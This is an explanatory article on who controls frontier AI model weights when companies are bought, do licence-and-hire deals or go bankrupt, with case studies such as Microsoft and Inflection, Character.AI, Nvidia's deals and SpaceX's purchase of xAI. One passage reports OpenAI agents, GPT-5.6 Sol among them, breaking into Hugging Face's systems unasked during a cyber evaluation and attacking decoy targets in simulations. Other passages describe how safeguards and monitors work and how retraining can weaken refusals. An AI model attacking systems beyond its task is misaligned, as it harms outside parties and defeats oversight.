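# Custody of frontier model weights in acquisitions, licence-and-hire deals and bankruptcies

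## What it means for model weights to change hands

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. Together with a comparatively small amount of code, they make up the model, so anyone with the file and enough computing power can run and alter it. When an AI company is bought, loses its staff to a larger rival or runs out of money, its weights can pass to a new holder, or to several at once. Custody of the weights means actual control over every copy and over who may use them, as distinct from legal ownership. It matters most for frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, uses that term for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development.

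### A file that copies perfectly

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes the contents of a weights file in lay terms: matrix number 5 in layer 3 of the model has the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on, through billions of entries. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they do not write the values. A training algorithm adjusts them step by step until the model performs well. The result is a very large but otherwise ordinary digital file, and an exact copy does everything the original does.

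Model weights differ from the assets that the law of sales developed around. A seller who hands over a factory no longer occupies it, and the buyer can see that. Anyone can read how a patented invention works, and the buyer of the patent pays for the right to stop others from using it. Much of the value of weights depends on secrecy, yet the seller can keep a copy after handing them over.

Suppose a developer trains a model on rented servers, lets one large customer run it on the customer's own machines, and borrows money against its technology. The cloud host and the customer now have copies of the weights. The developer's engineers keep backups and checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved at different stages of training, and the lender may have asked for a deposited copy as security. If the developer then sells the model, the buyer gets title on the date set in the contract,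 and all of those copies still work. The buyer can demand that the others delete their copies and certify it, but searching the disks a seller chooses to show cannot prove that no other copies exist.

Encryption helps to some extent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra lists checkpoint encryption among the steps the company took to secure its internal work. An encrypted copy is useless without its key, so custody of the weights depends partly on custody of the keys, and a careful buyer would want to know who holds them. Encryption does not help with a copy that a licensee already runs, since a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them.

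Legal title does little to help an owner get a copy of model weights back. When Meta's Llama model appeared on unofficial sites in 2023, the company sent takedown notices under US copyright law. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

### What a deal can transfer

A deal over a model can transfer at least five things separately: legal ownership, possession of the file, permission to use it, the staff's know-how, and the supporting code, data and computing power.

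Title is legal ownership, and it is unusually hard to say what the owner of model weights owns. Henderson and Lemley think that US copyright probably does not cover weights. Copyright requires a human author who exercised creative control, but a largely automated and partly random process sets the values of the weights. The US statute also excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and weights look much like one of these. There is a reasonable counterargument, which they address. Courts treat verbatim copying of object code (the ones and zeros that a computer executes) as infringement even though people cannot read it, and someone who takes a weights file also copies it verbatim. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights.

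*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether a developer's choice of data, algorithms and parameters amounts to authorship. It also complicates any purchase of weights, because if weights count as a compressed copy of the training data, the owners of rights in that data may also have rights in the weights.

If copyright is this uncertain, mainly contract and trade-secret law restrain a seller or licensee who keeps a copy. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of service bind at most the parties who deal with the developer, so a third party who picks up a model's outputs has agreed to nothing. The same should hold for a stranger who obtains the weights from a careless licensee. Among law firms that advise buyers, Katten warns that a schedule of registered rights seldom answers the ownership questions in an AI deal, and Revera's *Valuing an AI Asset in M&A*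 tells investors to assess rights in the source code, the model, the training data, the weights and the training infrastructure.

Possession, meaning having a working copy of the weights, confers capability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, observes that an adversary with a frontier model's weight file can run the model at once and fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of new examples) without doing any more research. The observation concerns thieves, but it applies equally to purchasers. Any holder of a frontier model still needs a good deal of hardware to run it at scale.

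Permission usually takes the form of a licence. Under a non-exclusive licence the owner keeps the technology and may license it to others, so one sale process can produce both an owner and a licensee. The bankrupt chatbot company Character.AI chose one bidder for its models and Disney for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of its intellectual property, as it reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It matters a good deal whether a licence comes with a copy of the file or only with access to a model that runs on somebody else's servers. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, a February 2026 article for insolvency lawyers by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, makes this distinction between bankrupt companies that have fine-tuned another firm's model under licence and possess the resulting files, and those that have only a contract for access.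 In both cases a bankruptcy sale can pass on only what the company had. The article deliberately leaves out companies that develop and provide their own models, which is the case that matters for frontier weights.

Know-how is held mostly by people. Weights can be stored on a few secured servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the techniques behind them as scattered across code, documents, conversations and memories. Weights let the recipient use one model, while the techniques let it build the next one if it has the computing power, data and engineers. Access to weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, but staff and weights can still be separated. Character.AI's core team left for Google, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*, and the company carried on running its platform.

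Someone who holds only the weights can probably get the model to run, but will find it harder to maintain or improve without related assets, such as the software that serves it to users, the training data and the contracts for computing power. Some of these assets may not survive a sale. For example, a cloud contract can contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the host rights, such as termination, when its customer gets a new owner.

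### Five routes to a new holder

In a purchase of the company, the buyer acquires the shares. The company keeps its assets, and its files need not move. In a purchase of assets, the buyer acquires particular assets, such as the models and the brand, but not the company itself or most of its debts. In a licence-and-hire deal, such as Microsoft's with the start-up Inflection in 2024, one company hires most of another's key staff and licenses its technology, and the other company continues to exist.

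The remaining routes begin when a company cannot pay its debts. A secured creditor, a lender with a claim on particular assets, may seize those assets if the borrower defaults. For AI companies, according to Chafetz and colleagues, the first questions to settle are whether the borrower owns the assets and whether such a claim can attach to them. In an insolvency sale, a court approves the sale of a bankrupt company's assets, in the United States usually under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code.

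The table gives the usual position under each route. Contracts can change almost any entry in it.

| Route | Title | File | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the company | Stays with the company, which now belongs to the buyer | Stays in place, under the buyer's control | Comes along, for as long as the staff stay |
| Purchase of assets | Passes to the buyer | Buyer gets a copy; seller has one until it deletes it | Stays with the seller's staff, except those the buyer hires |
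| Licence-and-hire deal | Stays with the old company | Old company, and the buyer too if the licence includes the weights | Mostly goes to the buyer |
| Seizure by a lender | Passes to the lender, or to whoever buys from it, if its claim covers the weights | Lender, if it can get a working copy; the borrower and its cloud host may still have theirs | Stays with the borrower's staff |
| Insolvency sale | Passes to the winning bidder, as far as the bankrupt company had it | Winning bidder; earlier licensees may still have copies | Goes wherever the remaining staff go |

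Buying the company is the easiest of these to overlook. Custody changes even though no file leaves its server, because the new owner appoints the people who decide on access. A rule that covered only the movement of files would not apply. If a lender seizes the weights, knowing who the lender is does little to predict where they will end up, because a bank has no staff to run a model and strong reasons to sell it.

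### Why the holder's identity matters

Who owns a piece of software makes little difference to the public in most cases, but developers' own findings in 2026 suggest that some models are an exception. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model meets that threshold if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from beginning to end.

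In expert-led assessments, Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine once the browser opened a web file. On an internal set of 20 recent high-severity vulnerabilities, it found and used two further flaws that were previously unknown. OpenAI ran these tests itself and sells the product, but the finding also set the company back, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation of two successors, which rates both as Critical for cybersecurity and High, a lower level, for biological and chemical capabilities.

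OpenAI released Astra because it judged the risk of severe harm to be sufficiently low with its safeguards in place, and most of those safeguards are outside the weights file. Classifiers, which are separate programs, check activity on the company's systems for misuse. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Access tiers limit the more dangerous functions to certain customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a November 2026 model for finding and exploiting security flaws that went only to a small group of vetted customers. These safeguards work because users have to go through OpenAI. Someone who runs the weights on other machines has no account that OpenAI could suspend, and no classifier checks the requests unless the holder installs one.

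Refusals are a partial exception, because training builds them into the weights and they transfer with the file. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a holder can retrain the model to weaken them. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to prevent harmful modification of openly released weights, although researchers were working on methods to make it harder and more expensive. A private buyer has the same technical ability to modify the weights as someone who downloads an open model.

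An accident in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much the safeguards around a model's weights matter. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it used in its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, much the same weights that were acceptable with those safeguards attacked an outside company without them, though nobody had asked for the attack. Another model, Astra, did better without the safeguards. In simulated versions of the evaluation, it never went after the decoy targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests. Good behaviour that doesn't depend on safeguards would pass to a new owner with the weights, at least until somebody retrained the model.

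The rules that call for these safeguards do not transfer with the weights either. Fortune describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an internal policy. Unless a law or contract required otherwise, a buyer of OpenAI's shares could rewrite it, and a buyer of the weights alone would not be bound by it.

Developers guard the files that hold model weights. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter rules for work on Astra included stronger protection of model weights, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security among the company's blocking interventions. Such measures can prevent theft, but they don't stop a lawful buyer, who gets access to the weights as part of the deal.

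### Owners nobody has checked

An unvetted owner is a holder whose ownership, security and intended use have not been checked by a public body or under a binding contract. The term does not imply bad intent. An honest company with poor security can lose a dangerous model to a thief within weeks, and a company with good security may plan uses that the seller would have refused. Currently, a customer must satisfy OpenAI before sending questions to GPT-6 Cyber, but a company that bought a comparable model outright from a failing developer might have to satisfy only the seller and its creditors.

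Most failing developers probably won't have a model worth worrying about, since companies at the frontier attract money and those behind it run out. But some could, because a model falls behind the frontier whenever rivals release better ones, without losing any of its abilities. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do to defended systems. A model that meets it will become less dangerous as defenders repair their software, but that may take much longer than its fall in the rankings.

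A buyer's nationality is a weak guide to how well it would guard model weights. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign acquisitions for risks to national security, but it does not review purely domestic purchases. Yet a domestic buyer can be just as obscure as a foreign one. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the eventual winner of Character.AI's app and models was a Delaware company that was one day old when Character.AI put it forward as a bidder. Its backer, a New York investment firm, became public only because the judge made disclosure a condition. Character.AI ran a consumer chatbot, so the case is evidence of how little a court may know about a bidder, not evidence about dangerous capabilities.

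## Licence-and-hire deals: what the records show

Companies rarely publish the contracts for licence-and-hire deals, so most of what the public knows about them comes from announcements and from press reports of prices and headcounts. The main exception is Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024, because Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated it as a possible merger. The CMA's 56-page decision, *Microsoft Corporation's Hiring of Certain Former Employees of Inflection* (2024), draws on the agreements, internal documents from both companies, and evidence from investors, competitors and potential customers.

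### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Inflection, founded in 2022, developed its own foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) and a companion chatbot called Pi. Its latest model at the time was Inflection 2.5. The CMA judged Pi's general intelligence and accuracy broadly comparable to those of many competitors, so the model behind it was probably not far from the frontier in early 2024.

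The deal had five parts. Microsoft offered jobs to almost the whole team, and two of the co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, became chief executive and chief scientist of Microsoft AI. In exchange for a payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring, and the job offers depended on this waiver. Microsoft bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. It also enlarged its existing credit line to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money. Under a transition services agreement, some of the engineers who had just left would give Inflection technical support for a limited period.

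In the public version, the CMA removed the sums paid and the number of people hired. Press reports in March 2024 put the total at about $650 million, most of it for the licence.

The licence is the part of the deal that matters most for custody. According to the CMA, it covered all of Inflection's existing intellectual property relevant to developing foundation models and chatbots. A footnote lists what that property included, but the list is redacted, as is a further right that the licence gave Microsoft. Since the licence covered property that existed on the date of the agreement, it could have included Inflection 2.5 but not models that Inflection trained later. The published terms do not show whether Microsoft received a copy of the weights.

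Microsoft's explanation of the licence suggests that it may not have needed a copy of the weights. It told the CMA that the licence was there so that its new employees could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit, and a promise not to sue can do that without the transfer of any files. Microsoft also said that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users, since it had already built its own assistant, Copilot. The CMA was not persuaded that the licence was so limited. It pointed out that Microsoft had gained almost all of Inflection's employees, their know-how and access to Inflection's intellectual property, and that this combination let the team continue its earlier plans for consumer products.

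The deal also gave Microsoft access to computing clusters, but the public version omits the terms. Inflection had already worked with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it described as one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Machines used for training usually hold checkpoints of the model until somebody wipes them. If Microsoft took over machines that Inflection had used, custody of the weights would have depended partly on who wiped the disks and when. The CMA had no reason to examine this, because its conclusion did not depend on the clusters.

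### How a team can count as an enterprise

UK merger control applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. The law defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities, so it need not be a company. Buying "bare assets", such as equipment available on the open market, does not count as acquiring an enterprise. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had acquired something that let part of Inflection's business continue, and whether the assets were worth more in combination than if bought separately.

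Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that the employees it hired had each chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. It also said that Inflection still owned its products and intellectual property and could license them to anyone, and so still controlled what happened to them.

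The CMA looked at the economic result instead. Almost the whole team had moved to Microsoft together, bringing its projects, priorities and ways of working, and had continued at least its consumer work there. Microsoft could not have achieved this by hiring the same number of engineers one at a time. The CMA held that the team and its know-how would have been enough to make an enterprise even without further assets. The licence only reinforced this conclusion. The CMA reasoned that AI products quickly become obsolete without continued development, so intellectual property is unlikely to keep its competitive value without people who can develop it.

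This makes sense for competition but works poorly for custody, because a model keeps its abilities even after customers stop using it. A regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities would have to examine the licence and the weights file as closely as the team.

An enterprise alone did not give the CMA jurisdiction. Inflection's sales were too small for the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test, which requires both businesses to supply the same kind of service and together account for at least 25% of its supply in the UK. The CMA measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, when Inflection's Pi and Microsoft's Copilot each had at most 5%. The combined share was 60% to 70% only because the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft. It did so because it considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. Under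 the same tests, a buyer with no chatbot of its own could have hired the same team and taken the same licence without a UK merger review, even if its owners were obscure.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA considered whether the deal might harm competition in consumer chatbots or in foundation models, and found neither likely. Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots in the CMA's data, and its share did not grow in early 2024 while many competitors gained users. Inflection thought that Pi's emotional intelligence set it apart, but competitors generally saw limited value in Inflection's approach to it, and many said that other companies' chatbots had such abilities too. Potential business customers saw nothing in Inflection's models that they could not get from better-established suppliers. The CMA therefore cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 without an in-depth investigation.

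The CMA's duty in merger cases is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. Both of its questions were about whether customers would get worse products or pay more, and it was not asked to decide whether the weights were safe. The evidence that supported clearance would have worried a regulator responsible for custody of the weights. Inflection had few users, and Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to fund the development of Inflection's models. Losing such a company does little harm to competition, but the company may also struggle to pay for security.

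The CMA's formal inquiry would also have come too late to help. The companies announced the deal on 19 March 2024 and carried it out without waiting for approval. The CMA invited comments from 24 April and began its formal inquiry on 16 July, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). By then the staff had moved and the licence was in force. If the licence came with a copy of the weights, Microsoft could have had it for months.

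### What became of Inflection 2.5

The model stayed with Inflection, which appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement. Inflection then shifted its focus from consumers to businesses, and announced that it would offer Inflection 2.5 to other companies through licensing partnerships and an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on somebody else's servers. According to the CMA, customers would be able to get the model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, among other places.

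API customers never receive the model's weights, but a licensing partner may get a copy to run on its own machines. Running the model on Azure could put a working copy in Microsoft's data centres even if the March licence did not include one. A hosting contract would presumably limit what Microsoft could do with that copy.

Inflection had lost most of the people who knew the system. The CMA noted that the transition agreement was needed so that former employees, who by then worked for Microsoft, could help the new ones. Such support can easily involve access to the systems where the weights are stored. On 26 August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on free use of Pi to reduce strain on its computing resources. After the deal, a small company with new management had custody of a capable model and planned to distribute it more widely than before, though none of this is evidence of a security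 failure.

### The deals that followed

In August 2024, the chatbot company Character.AI announced that it would give Google a non-exclusive licence to its current language-model technology. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with some of the research team. The press reported a price of about $2.7 billion for the deal. Most of the staff stayed, and the company kept its models until it put them up for sale in its 2026 bankruptcy. The announcement did not make clear whether Google would get a copy of the weights, as "technology" can mean weights, code, methods or only the right to use them. If Google did take a copy under its licence, the buyer in 2026 got a model that Google already had.

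Amazon was more specific about what it licensed. In June 2024 it hired the leaders and some of the staff of Adept, a start-up that built software agents, and licensed Adept's agent technology, its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and some of its datasets. Two months later it hired the three founders and about a quarter of the staff of the robotics company Covariant, and took a non-exclusive licence to its robotic foundation models. A licence that explicitly covers models is more likely to come with weights than one that refers only to technology. But Covariant's models controlled warehouse robots and Adept's were built to operate office software, so neither deal involved a general-purpose frontier model.

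In 2025 Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers. It took no stake in the company, according to The National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*. Days later another AI company, Cognition, announced that it would buy the rest of Windsurf. A licence-and-hire deal can therefore be followed by a full sale of the remaining assets to a different buyer.

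Nvidia has made at least three licence-and-hire deals. In a March 2026 letter to the company, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) describe its agreement with the chip designer Groq, announced on 24 December 2025, as a $20 billion non-exclusive licence to chip designs, with many key employees moving to Nvidia. CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* gives the price as $17 billion. Accounts of how many staff moved also vary, from a few executives to most of the workforce. Nvidia also obtained the technology and hired the chief executive of Enfabrica, another hardware company, for about $900 million. Neither of these two deals involved the weights of a frontier model, but they are included here because they have the same legal form, and because the Groq deal has drawn more official attention than any deal over models since Inflection.

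Nvidia's 2026 agreement with Poolside, which develops AI systems for programming, comes closer to the subject. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) describes a non-exclusive licence to the software with which Poolside built its models, job offers to 109 employees and a further $1 billion investment in the company. The three founders stayed. Poolside told its investors in a letter that the deal was "not an acquisition" and "not an acquihire".

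Reports disagree about what Nvidia licensed. Dina describes a licence for model-building software, while Asianet Newsable, relying on Bloomberg, reports in *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside* that Nvidia is paying for AI models. The difference matters for custody because a licence to the software would let Nvidia train similar models without receiving Poolside's weights, while a licence to the models could make Nvidia a second holder of those weights. Readers cannot tell which account is right without seeing the contract.

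The risk in this instance is probably small. JawaPos' *Nvidia Gandeng Poolside dalam Kesepakatan USD 6 Miliar* (2026), an Indonesian news report, describes Poolside's Laguna models as small enough to run on a single Nvidia processor. It also says that the staff who move will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. What they learned at Poolside may therefore contribute to models that have no custodian, and a check on Nvidia as a holder of Poolside's weights would not cover this.

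The table compares the deals, using prices reported by the press or the parties. "Not announced" means that the companies gave no price when they announced the deal.

| Deal and date | Price | Staff who moved | Licence | Who kept the models | Frontier weights at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650m | Almost the whole team, including two co-founders | Non-exclusive; intellectual property as at the date of the agreement | Inflection | Probably close to the frontier |
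| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not announced | Leaders and part of the team | Agent technology, multimodal models, some datasets | Adept | No |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7bn | Both founders and some researchers | Non-exclusive; current language-model technology | Character.AI, until its bankruptcy sale | Doubtful; consumer chat models |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | Not announced | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | Non-exclusive; robotic foundation models | Covariant | No |
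| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4bn | Chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers | Non-exclusive | Windsurf, which Cognition then bought | No; a coding tool |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, 2025 | About $900m | Chief executive and other staff | Non-exclusive; hardware technology | Not applicable | No |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17bn or $20bn | Chief executive, other executives and engineers | Non-exclusive; chip designs | Not applicable | No |
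| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6bn, plus a $1bn investment | Job offers to 109 people; founders stay | Non-exclusive; model-building software or models, depending on the report | Poolside | Doubtful; small models |

Two other arrangements only partly fit the licence-and-hire pattern. In 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and gave Scale AI's chief executive a leading role in Meta's AI laboratory. Disney hired staff from Character.AI during the 2026 bankruptcy.

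The table offers little evidence that frontier weights regularly change hands through licence-and-hire deals. At most one of the eight deals, Inflection's, involved a model close to the best of its time, and nobody outside the parties can confirm that the weights were transferred. Companies with the strongest models have had no need to sell their teams. If one of them ran short of money, though, a buyer could use this well-tested deal structure.

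### What the competition authorities have done

In the United States, companies generally have to report large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before closing. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With "acqui-hiring" In The Tech Sector* gives the threshold as $133.9 million, and every reported price in the table is several times that. But the duty applies to purchases of shares, assets or control. Companies that make licence-and-hire deals describe them as hiring plus a non-exclusive licence, and so have not filed.

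In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers, which examined them as investments and partnerships rather than as transfers of staff (FTC, 2025). On 16 January 2026 the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg Television that it was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure that they were not a way around merger review, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*. He ruled out a single rule for all such deals but thought that the agency might issue guidance. By late February there was still little guidance or litigation on the subject, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026).

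The agencies could challenge these deals with two legal arguments. The narrower one is that a company structured a deal to avoid reporting it, which US rules forbid. Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* describes Ferguson's inquiry as partly about whether some of these deals broke that rule. The broader argument rests on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, which prohibits acquiring any part of a company's assets where this may substantially lessen competition. According to the National Law Review, the legal scholar David T. Wong argues that a start-up's skilled staff can be such an asset, and that hiring them away can therefore break the law even if nobody buys the company.

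Wong's argument resembles the CMA's but is harder to make. British law covers the activities of a business, which a team can carry on. The American statute refers to assets, and a company does not own its employees, who are free to leave. Treating them as assets could also make ordinary recruitment legally risky, which would harm the workers competition law is supposed to protect. Nvidia made a similar point about Groq when it defended the right of inventors and workers to pursue their dreams.

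The most advanced US case concerns Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department had been investigating the deal since shortly after its announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. According to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*, people with knowledge of the inquiry thought the department might impose a fine but would probably not require the companies to undo the deal. They said it might also find no wrongdoing. Bloomberg had reported in May 2025 that the department was looking at Google's deal with Character.AI.

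The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains why such a case may be hard to win. Antitrust authorities usually look for a change of control, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. Groq still exists and can license its designs to others. The authorities would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger in practice. Nvidia's repeated use of this structure may help them, because it makes each deal look less like an isolated commercial decision.

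Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let large technology companies avoid the usual reviews. In their letter to Nvidia, Warren and Blumenthal cited a description of the Groq deal as giving Nvidia "all of Groq's assets". That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that Groq still sells cloud computing and has raised new money.

European authorities have found that merger rules can cover licence-and-hire deals, but they did not apply them to Inflection's. In September 2024 the European Commission considered Inflection's agreements together and stated that they amounted to a merger under EU law. It dropped the matter because the deal fell below its thresholds and member states had withdrawn their requests for a review after a ruling by the EU's highest court. The Next Web suggests that EU rules may still have a gap, since neither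 a licence nor a round of hiring is a merger by itself. Two months after the Commission's statement, Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded that its merger rules could apply to such a deal in principle, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

### Do these deals escape review?

The deals escape automatic competition review. A company that buys a start-up for $2 billion in the United States must normally report the purchase and wait, whereas Google and Nvidia could sign, pay and start hiring at once. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq* confirms that nobody filed the Groq deal for review. When authorities do learn of such a deal, they learn of it from press coverage, after the companies have carried it out.

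Regulators can still investigate licence-and-hire deals. According to Mondaq, US agencies can investigate and challenge a deal even if nobody had to report it. In Britain, the CMA asserted jurisdiction over the Inflection deal, demanded internal documents from both sides and extended its deadline when they failed to supply them in time. Its decision means that hiring a team may be enough to bring similar deals under its jurisdiction. CFIUS, which reviews foreign investment in the US, had no role because Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia are all American companies.

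If the law treated every licence-and-hire deal as a merger, as the critics want, officials would learn of each deal in advance and the parties would have to hand over the contract. Both would help with custody, since it is far easier to attach conditions to a file before someone has copied it. But these would be competition officials, who would ask whether the buyer was gaining too much power in a market. That question suits a deal with Microsoft but is nearly irrelevant to a deal with an unknown investment fund, and a fund with no AI business would pass more easily than Microsoft did.

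Penalties are also a poor fit. A fine punishes the buyer but leaves every copy of the weights in place. An order to undo the deal could end the licence and perhaps release the staff from their new contracts, but the buyer would still have to delete the weights, and the authority would have to trust that it had done so.

So far the buyers have been some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford better security than the start-ups they dealt with, so the company left behind may be the weaker custodian. Some of these companies do well. Poolside kept its founders and attracted an investment at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. Groq's investors valued the continuing company at $3.5 billion in August 2026, according to Dina, well below what Nvidia had paid for the licence and staff. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy a little over two years after its founders left for Google.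 Blaming the deal would require more evidence, but a company that has lost its leading researchers and paid out much of the proceeds to investors has fewer resources to survive a setback, and if it fails, its weights go on sale again.

Inflection's case shows how much can remain hidden even after a regulator has read the contract. The CMA withheld the list of licensed property and the extra right that Microsoft obtained, presumably because the companies regarded both as commercially sensitive. Establishing who could run Inflection 2.5 in late 2024 would require knowing whether Microsoft received the weights file, whether it could modify the model or pass it to its partners, and whether it had to delete its copy if the licence ended. Other relevant terms include what security each side had promised and whether Inflection could sell the model to anyone it liked. The public has even less information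 about the other deals in the table, because no regulator has published a comparably detailed decision on them.

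## Full acquisitions and long-term licences: what the records show

A company that buys another outright needs no licence to its model weights, because the business that holds them joins the buyer's group and brings all its copies. These purchases usually leave better public records than licence-and-hire deals. The parties tend to announce a price and a closing date, and a listed company has to tell its investors about a large purchase. But these records cover shares and money, so readers have to infer what happened to the weights.

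### xAI and SpaceX

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has had a new parent company since 2 February 2026, when Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it. According to Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika*, xAI's holding company had itself taken over the parent of the social network X in March 2025, so SpaceX got both businesses at once. SpaceX filed to register its shares for public sale on 20 May 2026. By mid-June they were trading at a price that valued the company at $2.64 trillion, as Fortune (2026) reported.

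Musk and the press described SpaceX's acquisition of xAI as a share exchange through a reverse triangular merger, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). In such a deal, the buyer sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into the target. The target survives as the buyer's wholly owned subsidiary, and its shareholders receive shares in the buyer. xAI therefore survived as a subsidiary of SpaceX and, by press accounts, kept its own contracts and debts. It would also have kept its property, including whatever rights it had in the Grok weights, and no files had to be moved. This account is provisional. The blog noted in March that, because the deal was private, everything outsiders knew about its form was indirect or speculative.

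xAI had a whole family of models by then. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the Grok language models, a version for writing code, a voice agent and generators of images and video. Development continued under the new owner. In July 2026 the combined AI business, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5, which Musk compared to Anthropic's Opus models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) mentions a company chart that shows it ahead of Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Those are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that SpaceX controls models at or near the frontier.

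How much custody changed is debatable. Musk led both companies before the merger and leads the combined one, but the organisation around him is different, because SpaceX is a space and defence contractor with its own directors, security staff and government customers. The stock market listing probably matters less, since public shareholders cannot ask for a copy of the weights and listing obliges a company to disclose more.

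Public accounts of the merger mention no review of who would control the Grok models. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) names the law firms on each side and describes the plan to launch data centres into space. The Federal Communications Commission was examining a SpaceX filing for a system of orbital data centres at the time, but TechInformed treats this as a separate matter. An antitrust review may have taken place without public knowledge, since US merger filings are confidential. Regulators would probably have found little to object to, because one company sold launches and satellite internet while the other sold AI. Both companies were American, so CFIUS had no obvious role.

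### How OpenAI reacted to Cursor's new owner

SpaceX's next large purchase was Anysphere, the start-up that developed the coding tool Cursor. SpaceX announced the $60 billion all-stock deal in June 2026 and completed it on 14 August. Cursor let programmers choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI, which had supplied it for nearly four years.

The two companies began developing a model together before the purchase. In a June statement quoted by Fortune, SpaceX said SpaceXAI had spent months "jointly training a model with Cursor". SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, a model of roughly frontier quality, five weeks before the purchase closed, and Axios describes it as trained alongside Cursor. Cursor may have held a copy of the weights, or it may only have supplied data and tests. If the purchase had fallen through that July, Cursor could have run the model itself only if it held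 a copy.

On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the supply contract. It published its reasons the same day in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. The main reason was that "we cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms". OpenAI based this on two earlier episodes. It accused Twitter, now X, of breaking the terms of its contract after Musk bought the company. It also pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to pass on some of its abilities.

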